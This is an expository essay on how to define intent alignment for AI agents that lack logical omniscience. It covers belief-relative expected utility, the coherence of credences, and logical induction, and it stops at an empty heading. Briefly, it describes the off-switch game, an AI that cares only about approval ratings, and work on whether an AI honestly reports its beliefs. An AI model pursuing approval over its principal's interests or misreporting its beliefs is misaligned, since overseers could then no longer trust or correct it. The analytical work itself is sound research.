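# Defining intent alignment for agents that cannot see all the consequences of their beliefs

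## What does it mean to judge an AI's alignment by its own beliefs?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people want them to act. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants, whether or not it succeeds. The principal is the person or group whose wishes the system ought to serve. What an agent tries to do depends on what it believes, so mathematical definitions of intent alignment tend to refer to the agent's own beliefs, which they model using probability theory. Standard probability theory describes a reasoner that already knows everything its beliefs imply, including the result of any calculation it has the data for. No person or machine reasons like that, so it is unclear what these definitions mean for real agents.

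### Trying, as opposed to succeeding

The usual starting point is a definition by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI A aligned with an operator H, the principal, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He repeated the definition on the podcast AXRP (2021) under the more specific name of intent alignment.

Christiano models alignment on a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect, or foresee one without knowing that H would mind it. The assistant might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. For Christiano, none of these mistakes makes the assistant less aligned, because alignment concerns motives rather than knowledge or ability. But if an assistant cannot recognize H or communicate with H at all, it may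 be meaningless to ask whether it is aligned.

The definition also has to specify what counts as "what H wants" when the agent is wrong about it. Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Philosophers of language distinguish two readings of "A is trying to do what H wants." On the *de re* reading, the sentence is about the thing H in fact wants, so it is false, because H wants oranges. On the *de dicto* reading, it is about the aim as A would describe it, so it is true, because A is trying to do *whatever H wants* and is mistaken about what that is. Christiano intends the de dicto reading. He grants that the de re reading would also be defensible, but it raises problems that he considers less urgent and likely to need different techniques.

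*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt et al., 2021) describes the attraction of separating intent from competence. If developers first give an agent the right intent and then make it competent, any remaining failures will come from mistakes rather than malice, which might rule out the most damaging behavior. But intent and competence are not always easy to separate. A system might infer H's wishes from H's behavior using a bad theory of how humans behave, and end up completely wrong about H. It is still trying, de dicto, to do what H wants, but it might act exactly like a system that never cared about H.

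*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone, and that an assessor should compare behavior with intentions or other targets fixed beforehand, not reconstructed from what eventually happened. This seems right but incomplete. An assessor who has written down in advance exactly what H wanted must still decide whether to use the agent's information, the assessor's own, or everything that was true at the time to work out which action would have served it.

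### The belief-relative definition

Christiano calls the 2018 definition "extremely imprecise" because of the expressions "trying" and "what H wants." Three years later, Kenton and colleagues wrote that researchers did not know how to define mathematically what it means for an AI to have an intent. One natural way to do so comes from decision theory and requires two components.

The first is credence, a degree of belief given as a number from 0 to 1. For example, someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*). The second is utility, a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability if the agent takes that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories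 of Rational Choice* gives the slogan of expected utility theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility."

To get a definition of alignment, take the utilities from the principal and the probabilities from the agent. Write P_A for A's credences and U_H for H's utility. Then A is aligned at a choice if its action a maximizes

E[U_H | a] = Σ P_A(w | a) · U_H(w),

where the sum runs over all the ways w that things might turn out. This is the belief-relative definition.

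The definition handles the fruit example correctly, provided that the possibilities w include different things H might want. Suppose that H gets 10 from the preferred fruit and 4 from the other, and that A's credence that H prefers apples is 0.8. The expected value of apples is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, and that of oranges is 5.2. If those are the only options, A is aligned in buying apples, even if H would rather have had oranges. Now suppose A can also ask H first, which guarantees the right fruit but annoys H enough to subtract 1. Asking is worth 9, so A should ask. If A's credence had been 0.9, apples would have been worth 9.4, and A should have bought them without asking. Christiano wants an aligned AI to decide whether to ask by weighing its confidence against the importance of the matter and the annoyance of the question.

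Formal models like this predate Christiano's post. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot whose goal is to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or forbid it. Suppose it believes the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the human. Acting at once then has an expected value of 2, switching off 0, and waiting 5, since a rational human will allow the good action and stop the bad one. So the robot waits and does not disable its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add in a footnote that the switch would still be needed if the robot knew the human's utility perfectly, because the robot might lack a key fact the human has and choose something the human knows to be disastrous. In Christiano's terms,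 that robot is aligned but ill-informed.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. Their AI agent shares the principal's payoffs and chooses the option with the highest expected payoff under its own probabilities. They ask when the principal should be willing to let such an agent make every decision for her. Shared payoffs are not enough. She must also "totally trust" the agent's beliefs, which means that if she learns that the agent expects any quantity to be at least t, she must come to expect at least t herself. Belief-relative alignment is therefore not a sufficient reason to delegate, as one would expect, since it does not depend on what the agent knows.

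The belief-relative definition formalizes Christiano's idea but departs from it in at least two ways. First, an AI can meet the definition in a given choice with the wrong motive. If it cares only about its approval ratings, it may still pick the action it believes is best for H, because that action also earns the best rating. Second, and more important here, a well-meaning agent can fail the definition by making a mathematical error. Finding the action that maximizes E[U_H | a] is a mathematical problem, sometimes a very hard one, and an agent that tries to solve it may make an error and choose a different action. Read strictly, the formula counts that agent as misaligned, while on Christiano's account it has made an honest mistake. To agree with his account, the formula would have to treat the agent's uncertainty about mathematics the same way it treats its uncertainty about fruit.

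### The coin and the digit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates two kinds of ignorance using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running an algorithm you know. You might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss you did not see. You might also be unsure because you have not worked out what the algorithm will output, for example if it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd.

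The uncertainty about the coin is empirical. You can't work out how it landed by thinking, so you have to look. The digit involves logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what known facts, axioms or programs imply. You already have all the information that determines the digit, so thinking longer can and should change your mind.

Most practical questions involve both empirical and logical uncertainty, and the logical part can be much larger. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are smaller than the world they reason about, describes an extreme case in which an agent is certain which mathematical description matches its universe, including its physics and starting conditions, but is unsure of most of what that description implies. The agent has no empirical questions left, but it may still have no idea whether it will rain tomorrow.

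Probability theory has a good account of the coin, but its standard form permits only one answer for the digit. To see why, let φ be any logical truth.

1. If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
2. Every statement implies a logical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(φ).
3. The agent is certain that 1 + 1 = 2, so P(φ) = 1.

The argument is essentially one that Garrabrant and colleagues give for a digit of π, and they trace recognition of the problem to I. J. Good in 1950. A fact about π follows from the axioms of arithmetic, not from logic alone. This makes little difference, because an agent certain of the axioms is certain of something that implies the digit, so by line 1 it is also certain of the digit.

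Line 1 is hard to give up, because it follows from the probability axioms. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, states them for credences: a logical truth gets 1, a logical falsehood gets 0, and the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B, minus the credence in both. If A implies B, then "not A, or B" is a logical truth and gets 1. Applying the rule for "or" to it gives P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), which cannot be less than P(A). Credences that obey the axioms are called "coherent." So an agent with coherent credences is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it believes. As *Embedded Agency* puts it, "A Bayesian knows the consequences of all of its beliefs."

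Coherence is a severe demand on real reasoners. Pettigrew's example is a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables and has to find out whether ((p → q) → p) → p holds in every case. It does, so coherence requires the student to be certain of it before writing anything down. Pettigrew finds nothing irrational in a student who starts out unsure and grows more confident with each completed row, which seems right. An AI cannot meet the demand at all for a theory rich enough to include arithmetic, because no computable procedure can supply coherent credences over such a theory.

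### Where formal work on AI intentions makes this assumption

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed attempt among these works to define what it is for an AI to try to do something. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were the outcome guaranteed under that action too. For example, Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow, because she would no longer want to water them if they were sure to grow anyway.

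The formal version compares two expected utilities. The first is the agent's expected utility under π, the policy it follows. The second is its expected utility under an alternative policy π′, with certain outcomes held at the values they would have had under π. If the second is at least as high as the first, and no smaller set of outcomes would have closed the gap, then those outcomes were the reason for choosing π over π′, and the agent intended them. The condition that no smaller set would suffice excludes side effects. Both utilities are calculated from the agent's subjective causal model, which represents its beliefs about what causes what. Ward and colleagues illustrate why the agent's own model is used with the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to murder him, loses control of the car out of nerves, and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's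 model the pedestrian and the uncle are two people, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

The definition is relative to the agent's beliefs, and it handles missing empirical facts well but missing logical facts less easily. In the models that Ward and colleagues use, all the uncertainty is in the background variables. Once these and the agent's policy are fixed, the model's functions determine every other value, and the expected utilities use those values. An agent whose model includes a known program as one of these functions therefore gets the program's output right, however long the program runs. Treating the output as a background variable, as though a coin toss had decided it, avoids this problem for a single statement and a single choice. But this describes an agent that does not know which program it has, while the case of interest is an agent that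 knows the program but has not finished thinking about it. It also does not specify how the probabilities should change as the agent thinks.

The framework of Herrmann and colleagues has the same feature in a simpler form. It assigns probabilities to sets of possible states. If every state is logically possible, a logical truth holds in all of them, so it corresponds to the set of all states and gets probability 1. They acknowledge that real agents, neural networks in particular, rarely behave like the model's Bayesian maximizers. They defend the model as a benchmark, arguing that if delegation is this demanding with well-understood rational agents, it will hardly be easier with opaque ones. This is a fair defense of their result, but it doesn't explain how to apply the belief-relative formula to an agent that falls short of the benchmark.

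Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) are the most explicit about this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They ask whether training can make an AI report its beliefs honestly, and their main theorem is negative. They distinguish a model of the environment as it is from a model of the environment as the agent takes it to be. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model, given what the agent has observed. They say that truthfulness may be too much to ask of an agent with limited knowledge, but that honesty is always attainable. In a footnote, they consider that one agent might get more out of the same model than another because it is better at the mathematics, perhaps through having more computing power. They set this possibility aside and assume that all agents make optimal use of their world models.

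The assumption that an agent makes optimal use of its model is reasonable for the paper's first example, a weather reporter that guesses at sunshine from rainfall and temperature. It is harder to apply to another example, an AI that says whether a piece of code is correct. Whether the code is correct follows from the code and its specification, which the AI has already read. An agent that made optimal use of a model containing the code and the rules of the language would never be in doubt, so its honest answer would always be the truthful one. Any real system will be in doubt about some code, and it is not yet settled what "the most probable answer according to its own model" means for such a system.

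### A pump controller and three verdicts

In a simple example, an AI has to choose control software for a pump on behalf of its principal. On the principal's scale, Controller Y, an old design, is worth 50. Controller X is worth 100 if the statement φ, "this program never overflows in its first N steps," is true. If φ is false, the pump fails and X is worth −900. The AI has the full text of the program and knows exactly how the machine executes it, so it has nothing left to observe. It could settle φ by running the program for N steps or by finding a proof, but N is enormous and the proof is too long for the time it has. After running some tests and looking at similar programs, it has a credence of 0.9 in φ.

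At credence p in φ, X has an expected value of 100p − 900(1 − p) = 1000p − 900. At p = 0.9 this is 0, so Y is better by 50. The two are equal at p = 0.95, and X is better above that. In fact, φ is true.

If the AI were logically omniscient, its credence in φ would be 1, X would be worth 100, and it would choose X. But the AI in the example has a credence that the probability axioms do not allow, and there are at least three ways to define which choice would be aligned.

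The credence standard uses the agent's actual expectations, including its logical uncertainty. The truth standard uses everything the agent's evidence implies, even if the agent could not work it out. The derivation standard uses what the agent's own reasoning could prove within a stated budget of time or computation. It also needs a rule for statements the agent can neither prove nor disprove within that budget, and the simplest is to use the agent's credence.

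| Standard | Probability of φ | Value of X | Value of Y | Aligned choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.9 | 0 | 50 | Y |
| Truth | 1 | 100 | 50 | X |
| Derivation, budget equal to the time the AI has | 0.9 (φ unproved) | 0 | 50 | Y |
| Derivation, budget long enough for the proof | 1 | 100 | 50 | X |

The truth standard corrects only for ignorance that thinking could have removed, so it differs from judging by results. Suppose that Y's value of 50 is an average of 80 in a dry summer and 20 in a wet one, with even odds. The AI's evidence does not imply which kind of summer it will be, so Y still counts as worth 50 under the truth standard, even if the summer turns out wet.

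The truth standard can also favor the more cautious option. If φ is instead false, because of a rare overflow very late in the run, but the AI has a credence of 0.97 in φ after its tests, then X has an expected value of 70 and the AI installs it. The AI was aligned in that choice by the credence standard but not by the truth standard, because it had the program's text, which already implied a loss of 900.

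The credence standard comes closest to Christiano's assistant, who can be wrong while still trying to do what the human wants. But unlike the other two standards when φ is settled, it depends on the number 0.9. If the standard accepts any credence the AI happens to hold, an AI that reached 0.97 through careless thinking passes as easily as one that reached it through careful testing. The probability axioms can't be used to distinguish the two AIs, because they permit only a credence of 1 in φ when φ is true.

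## Why can no real reasoner's credences respect every logical consequence?

The pump AI's credence of 0.9 in φ breaks the probability axioms. A faster machine could obey them for φ by running the program for all N steps, but no machine can obey them for arithmetic as a whole. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove this in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* and work out how close a program can come.

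The title refers to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wanted a theory of probability that a "learning machine" could use for all of science. The theory would have to assign probabilities to the sentences of a language rich enough for scientific hypotheses, and the machine would need some way to obtain those probabilities. Mercier and colleagues take the first condition to require at least the language of arithmetic, which can also describe computer programs and what they do. To meet the second, they would ideally have a program that computes the probabilities.

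### Probability 1 for every truth of arithmetic

The most demanding version comes from a 1982 framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir. A credence function P must give probability 1 to every truth about the natural numbers. If two statements can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their probabilities. P must also satisfy Gaifman's condition, which covers statements that some number has a property ψ:

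P(some number has ψ) = the limit, as n grows, of P(0 has ψ, or 1 has ψ, or … or n has ψ).

So under Gaifman's condition, an agent can't be confident that some number has ψ and also confident, for each finite stretch of numbers, that no number in it has ψ. The condition seems reasonable if the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Mercier and colleagues show that, on that assumption, it follows from the other two requirements.

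No program can compute such credences, because they amount to a definition of arithmetical truth:

1. Suppose an arithmetical formula defines P, in the sense that for each sentence φ and each n it gives a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of P(φ). Any program that computes P yields a formula like this.
2. A second formula can then pick out the sentences with probability exactly 1, which are those whose every approximation is within 2⁻ⁿ of 1.
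3. Every true sentence has probability 1. Every false sentence has a true negation, so its own probability is 0. The second formula therefore picks out exactly the true sentences.
4. By a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, no arithmetical formula does that. If one did, a logician could construct a sentence that is true exactly when the formula does not pick it out, and so true exactly when it is not true.

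Arithmetic can't define these credences, which is a stronger result than saying no program can compute them. Arithmetic can define many things that no program can compute, such as the set of programs that eventually halt.

Gaifman and Snir knew about the problem, so they required a definition only for credences in simple empirical statements, such as "the fiftieth swan is white," and combinations of them, since these credences determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues reply that this abandons the reason for including arithmetic. The restriction also wouldn't help the pump AI, because φ is one of the statements it leaves out.

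A more promising change is to require P to give probability 1 only to what Peano arithmetic can prove, rather than to every truth, while still satisfying Gaifman's condition. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Let G be the statement "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes." PA can settle each instance of G by a finite calculation. If G is true, each instance has probability 1, and so does every finite collection of instances, so by Gaifman's condition G has probability 1 as well. If G is false, PA can prove that a particular number is a counterexample, so G has probability 0. Either way, the agent's credence in G matches the truth before anyone has proved or refuted it. Mercier and colleagues extend the argument, one quantifier at a time, to every sentence of arithmetic, so the credences again coincide with truth and Tarski's theorem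 applies as before.

We therefore have to drop Gaifman's condition. Without it, an agent can be certain of each instance of G and still have a credence of 0.7 in G, provided that PA neither proves nor disproves G. That seems sensible for someone who can check any instance but has no proof of G.

### Computable in the limit

The remaining requirement is ordinary coherence with provability in place of truth. Anything PA proves gets probability 1, and if PA proves that two statements are incompatible, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. Mercier and colleagues show that arithmetic can define credences like these. Their construction goes through all the sentences in a fixed order and accepts each one unless PA, together with the sentences accepted so far, refutes it, in which case it accepts the negation. Every accepted sentence gets probability 1 and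 every other sentence gets 0. The result is coherent, but an agent with only 0s and 1s has nothing to learn. Averaging several such functions, built on different assumptions about the empirical facts, gives credences between 0 and 1.

The instruction "unless PA refutes it" is hard for a computer to follow. A program can search for a refutation, but failing to find one in a million steps doesn't rule one out. So these credences are computable only in the limit, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value, but there may be no way to tell when they have settled.

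A simple case is whether a given program ever halts. A reasoner can run the program, guess "no" for as long as it keeps going, and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. The guesses end up right for every program. But a reasoner who has seen a billion guesses of "no" cannot tell from them whether the next one will be "yes."

In the halting case, the guess can at least change only once and in one direction. The credences over arithmetic are less well behaved. Suppose φ₁ and φ₂ are the first two sentences in the order, and a program searches for refutations while guessing at their probabilities:

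| Stage | What the search has just found | Guess for φ₁ | Guess for φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | PA and φ₁ together refute φ₂ | 1 | 0 |
| 80,000 | PA alone refutes φ₁ | 0 | 1 |

At stage 80,000 the program drops φ₁, which removes the case against φ₂, so its guess for φ₂ goes back up, though it may fall again later. Mercier and colleagues point out that at any finite stage, no one knows how close the current guess is to the final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but they usually know something about how fast the error shrinks as data accumulate. No such information is available here, and Mercier and colleagues conclude that for finite beings such credences are as useless as ones that arithmetic cannot define.

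They then prove that no program can do better while remaining coherent:

1. Suppose a program computes coherent credences P to any accuracy, and go through the sentences in order.
2. The probabilities of the first sentence and its negation add up to 1, so at least one of them is above 0. Compute both more and more accurately until one is certainly above 0, and keep that one.
3. Continue in the same way. If K is the conjunction of everything kept so far, then P(K and φ) + P(K and not φ) = P(K), which is above 0. So the program can always find a next sentence, φ or its negation, that leaves the whole collection with a positive probability.
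4. The kept sentences never contradict PA, because anything PA refutes has probability 0. They also include either φ or its negation for every φ.
5. The program has therefore decided every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting PA. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem says that no program can do this.

A program that produced only better and better lower bounds on each probability would also be impossible. Subtracting a lower bound on the probability of "not φ" from 1 gives an upper bound on the probability of φ, so such a program would compute P.

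A computer gets its credences by running a program, so if it has credences about arithmetic in general, they are not coherent. A definition of intent alignment that requires P_A to be coherent over arithmetic therefore applies to no actual computer. Someone could give a computer a finite list of sentences with coherent credences attached, but compiling the list would take the mathematical knowledge that the computer lacked, and the list would not cover any other sentences. Logical induction instead gives up coherence at every finite stage and recovers it only in the limit.

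### The cost of thinking

The problem with demanding coherence about φ alone is the cost of computation, which the theorems do not cover. The statistician Leonard Savage made this complaint in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

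Suppose a ticket costs 10 pence and pays £2 if a certain distant digit is 7, and finding the digit would take £5 of computer time. A sensible person has a credence of 0.1 that it is 7, values the ticket at 20 pence, and buys it without computing the digit. A coherent agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic already has a credence of 0 or 1, so it values the ticket at either nothing or £2.

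The philosopher Ian Hacking took up Savage's example the same year in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967). As Skipper and Bjerring (2020) explain in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Hacking replaces logical possibility with personal possibility. A statement is personally possible for you if you don't know it to be false. Your credence in B then has to be at least as high as your credence in A only if you know that "A and not B" is false. Hacking does not also require you to notice what follows by simple rules from what you already know, because he thinks this would bring back something close to "the divine sense of knowledge."

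On Hacking's account, an agent's own beliefs are whatever credences it has, provided that they fit the implications it knows about. The pump AI's 0.9 is acceptable, but so is almost any other credence if the AI has noticed few enough implications. Hacking hoped that betting would rule out some of these credences. In the traditional argument for coherence, a bookmaker can sell an incoherent agent a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss. Hacking allows only bookmakers who know no more than the agent does. Skipper and Bjerring quote Ellery Eells's 1985 reply that such a bookmaker will miss any incoherence the agent has missed. So an agent counts as rational as long as it is unaware of its mistakes, however glaring they are.

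Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal keeps more of the standard theory. Garber was interested in how scientists learn that a theory implies a known fact. A coherent agent can't learn this because it already knows every such implication. As Skipper and Bjerring describe it, Garber gives the agent a small language for the problem at hand and adds sentences of the form "A entails B." The probability axioms treat each of these as a statement with no internal structure, so the agent can be unsure of it and update on it later, as it would on the result of a coin toss. The pump AI could have a credence of 0.9 in "this text and these machine rules entail that there is no overflow in N steps," and raise it to 1 if it found a proof.

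Garber's approach is a natural way to model one hard question, but it still requires the agent to know every logical truth in its small language that depends only on "and," "or" and "not." The formula that Pettigrew's logic student must check contains only the letters p and q, so Garber's axioms require certainty about it from the start. Eells made this objection too. Skipper and Bjerring add that the approach misidentifies the limitation, since people struggle with logic mostly because they lack time and attention, not vocabulary. If the belief-relative definition follows Garber, it uses a coherent P_A over a language that somebody has chosen, and its verdict can depend on which entailments that person chose to treat as open questions.

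### Why respecting the obvious steps is too much

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, begin with an example where the standard theory leads to a plainly bad decision. Professor Moriarty has set John Watson a hard logic problem and will explode a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. It is seconds before noon, and Watson has never seen the problem. He then learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Looking at it takes a tiny bit of effort, and Watson should obviously be allowed to look. But the answer is a logical truth, so if Watson's credences are coherent, he is already certain of it. He would then learn nothing from the note, and looking at it would only waste effort.

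The simplest fix is to let Watson's credences be incoherent. Elga and Rayo object that this would permit Watson to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which is irrational for anyone who understands the word "and."

Incoherent credences can also make an act's expected utility depend on how the act is described. Elga and Rayo imagine someone who has to press a piano key with a finger of the left hand. "Use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" describe the same act, but an incoherent agent may expect different outcomes from them, so it is unclear which description the calculation should use. The belief-relative definition has the same problem, because it compares values of E[U_H | a], and a has to be described somehow. An AI could maximize the principal's expected utility under one description of its options and fail to under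 another.

Elga and Rayo show that there is no middle way in which credences respect the obvious entailments and are free to violate the others. Credences respect the entailment from A to B if the credence in B is at least as high as the credence in A. If each sentence in a chain obviously entails the next, and the credences respect every link, then the last sentence gets at least as much credence as the first. The credences therefore respect the entailment from the first sentence to the last, even if the chain is so long that this entailment is not obvious, as in many mathematical proofs.

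The pump makes a convenient example. Let S₀ state the program's text and the rules of the machine, of which the AI is certain. Suppose that a proof of φ from S₀ has 100 further lines, each following obviously from earlier ones, and let S₁, S₂ and so on up to S₁₀₀ include one more line each. The AI's credence in φ is 0.9. Since S₁₀₀ entails φ obviously, the AI's credence in S₁₀₀ can't be more than 0.9 if it is to respect that last step. Say it is exactly 0.9. The AI's credence has therefore fallen from 1 to 0.9 over 100 links, for instance by 0.001 at each:

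S₀: 1.000 → S₁: 0.999 → S₂: 0.998 → … → S₉₉: 0.901 → S₁₀₀: 0.900.

Each of these falls in credence violates an obvious entailment. The AI could confine the fall to a single link and respect the other 99, but it must violate at least one entailment. If it respects them all, its credence in φ is 1, and it installs Controller X.

The requirement could be weakened to let credence fall by up to 0.001 at an obvious step. This would permit all the numbers above and might be realistic, since people occasionally slip in easy inferences. But it would also allow someone to be 0.001 more confident in "sunny and windy" than in "sunny," a mistake that anyone could correct on noticing it. The weaker rule also doesn't specify how the AI should treat the 100th line after it has read and checked the first 99.

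### Several credence functions in one agent

Elga and Rayo's own solution is to give the agent more than one credence function. They take the idea from the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who held that a person can have information available for some purposes but not for others. For example, two people who can both spell "dreamt" are trying to complete a six-letter English word ending in MT, and only one of them thinks of it. The other can use the information when writing an essay, but not when solving this puzzle.

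An access table represents such an agent with rows that each pair a type of situation, which Elga and Rayo call a choice condition, with a coherent credence function. In the stuck solver's table, one row covers working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind and another covers working on it without "dreamt" in mind. Under the choice rule, an agent in choice condition c should maximize expected utility relative to P_c, the credence function in that condition's row.

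Logical competence is then a property of the whole table. Call a sentence salient if the agent is currently thinking about it. An agent that understands "and," "or" and "not" must apply them correctly in each row to the sentences salient there, but it need not apply them correctly to every sentence at once. This gets around the chain argument, because the table as a whole can respect every obvious step without any one row respecting them all.

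Thinking moves the agent from row to row and adds what it finds to each. Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S stands for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy":

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W)).

The first half is true exactly when S is. The second half requires W but denies that W and S are both true. So the whole sentence is a contradiction, though Watson does not see this at first. Suppose he starts with a credence of 0.2 in it. Taking the bet at once then looks attractive, with an expected value of 0.2 × £100 − £5 = £15. But he can also think first. As he considers each part of the sentence, he learns how its truth depends on the truth of its smaller parts. He updates on this until his credence in the whole sentence reaches 0, and he declines the bet.

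Elga and Rayo treat deciding whether to think as an ordinary choice, to be made by expected utility. Watson gives the sentence a 0.8 probability of being false, in which case settling the question would save him £5. If he expects thinking to settle it, thinking is worth up to £4 of effort. The same reasoning gives the right answer in Savage's example, where it could not be worth spending £5 on computing for a 10-pence ticket. But this approach starts a regress, because working out whether to think also takes thought. Elga and Rayo accept that at some point an agent has to go ahead without first working out whether thinking is worthwhile.

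If this account supplies the beliefs in the belief-relative definition, P_A becomes P_c, the row for the agent's situation when it chooses. Suppose an AI has read that a certain valve sticks in frost and will report this when asked, but does not bring it to mind when choosing a pump. The row for choosing pumps leaves this fact out, so the AI can install a pump that depends on the valve and still count as aligned, even though for Elga and Rayo it may be correct to say that the AI believes the valve sticks. They hold that beliefs belong to the whole table, and that the right beliefs to attribute are the ones that best predict how the agent is disposed to act across situations. A definition of alignment would therefore have to specify whether "the agent's own beliefs" means the row or the table.

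### Omniscience within a fragment

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that this only moves the problem into the individual rows. Each row is coherent over a set of possible worlds, and a possible world contains every consequence of what is true in it. Suppose an agent has some premises in one row and, in the same row, knows an inference rule in general form, such as "whenever 'A' and 'if A, then B' are true, 'B' is true." Then in that row the agent also has everything that follows from the premises by the rule, however long the derivation. Two premises and a couple of rules are enough to generate extremely complicated theorems.

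Elga and Rayo could deny that any row contains both the premises and the general rule. Bjerring and Tang think this would fragment the mind so severely that it couldn't reliably make even the simplest inferences. It also seems arbitrary to say that an ordinary agent can't know a general rule that first-year logic students learn. Elga and Rayo could say instead that the conclusion is not salient. But if S₁, S₂ and "S₁ and S₂" are all salient to someone, it is hard to see why "S₂, and S₁ and S₂" couldn't be.

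Elga and Rayo's theory lacks a good way to represent an agent that knows a rule in full generality but has not yet applied it. The objection does not show that the theory is inconsistent. Elga and Rayo construct a model in which Watson understands the connectives, as they define understanding, and still gives Moriarty's contradiction a credence of at least 1/8 when three sentences are salient and some part of the contradiction is not among them.

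The pump AI is that sort of agent. It knows the program's text and the general rule for how the machine moves from one state to the next. In every possible world where the machine has that text and follows that rule, it runs for N steps without overflowing. So any row that assigns probability 1 to both also assigns probability 1 to φ. Watson's bet avoids this because it depends on whether a *sentence* is true, and there are possible worlds where the word "and" means something else. But the pump's behavior doesn't depend on what any word means. To be unsure of φ, the AI would have to keep the text and the rule in separate rows, even though it can consult both at once.

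Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, reaches a similar conclusion on psychological grounds. Some people's beliefs clearly are fragmented, but it is implausible that fragmentation explains every missed consequence. Someone can have two axioms and a rule in mind for the same task and still not have derived the theorem. Soysal instead treats the ability to compute an answer as part of knowing it, which fits the pump AI better.

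### Limits on how credences change

Skipper and Bjerring accept the chain argument and conclude that we should look for logical competence in what an agent can come to believe by reasoning, not in its credences at one moment. Their model has a set R of simple inference rules and a number n of steps the agent can take. A set of premises n-entails a conclusion if the conclusion follows within n applications of the rules. Unlike ordinary entailment, n-entailment does not always chain. If A entails B in one step and B entails C in one step, it may take two steps to get from A to C.

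The agent's credences are spread over "worlds," which for this purpose can be any sets of sentences, including incomplete and contradictory ones. The credence in a sentence is the total probability of the worlds that contain it. Suppose an agent has three of them:

| World | Probability | Sentences it contains |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.5 | p; if p then q; if q then r |
| w₂ | 0.3 | p; if p then q; if q then r; r |
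| w₃ | 0.2 | not r |

Only w₂ contains r at first, so the agent's credence in r is 0.3. An agent with n = 1 can take one step of reasoning, which can add q to w₁ but not r. An agent with n = 2 can take a second step, which can add r to w₁ and so raise the agent's credence in r to 0.8. Reasoning fills in what each world contains but doesn't change the worlds' probabilities.

This handles the pump AI. The text and the rules can hold in all of its worlds while φ holds only in worlds with a total probability of 0.9, because the proof of φ is longer than n steps. The belief-relative definition could then use either the AI's present credences or those it could reach in n steps. Using the credences it could reach makes n part of the definition of alignment and leads toward the logics of limited deduction that are relevant to the derivation standard.

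The drawback is that the account requires almost nothing of credences at any given moment. It allows an agent to be more confident in "sunny and windy" than in "sunny" as long as the agent can correct this with a step of reasoning, and the piano player's problem of how to describe the options returns. The model also doesn't make 0.1 a better starting credence than 0.6 for the claim that a distant digit of π is 7. An agent who starts at 0.1 and one who starts at 0.6 could both compute the digit and become certain of the same answer, but at 10 pence a ticket the computation isn't worth doing, and the one who starts at 0.6 will pay far too much for tickets.

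## How does logical induction assign probabilities to unproved statements?

Logical induction judges credences about mathematics by whether someone could exploit them through betting. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's credences as market prices, let computer programs trade at those prices, and require that no fast program can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.6 that a distant digit of π is a 7 will overpay for a bet on it, and if it repeats this mistake for one digit after another, it can lose an unlimited amount. They prove that a computer can produce credences that meet the requirement, though their method is far too slow to use.

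Hacking's bookmakers could know no more than the agent, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues limit the traders' computing time. A trader can profit from a pattern the reasoner has overlooked if a program can find the right trades quickly.

### Shares, theorems and traders

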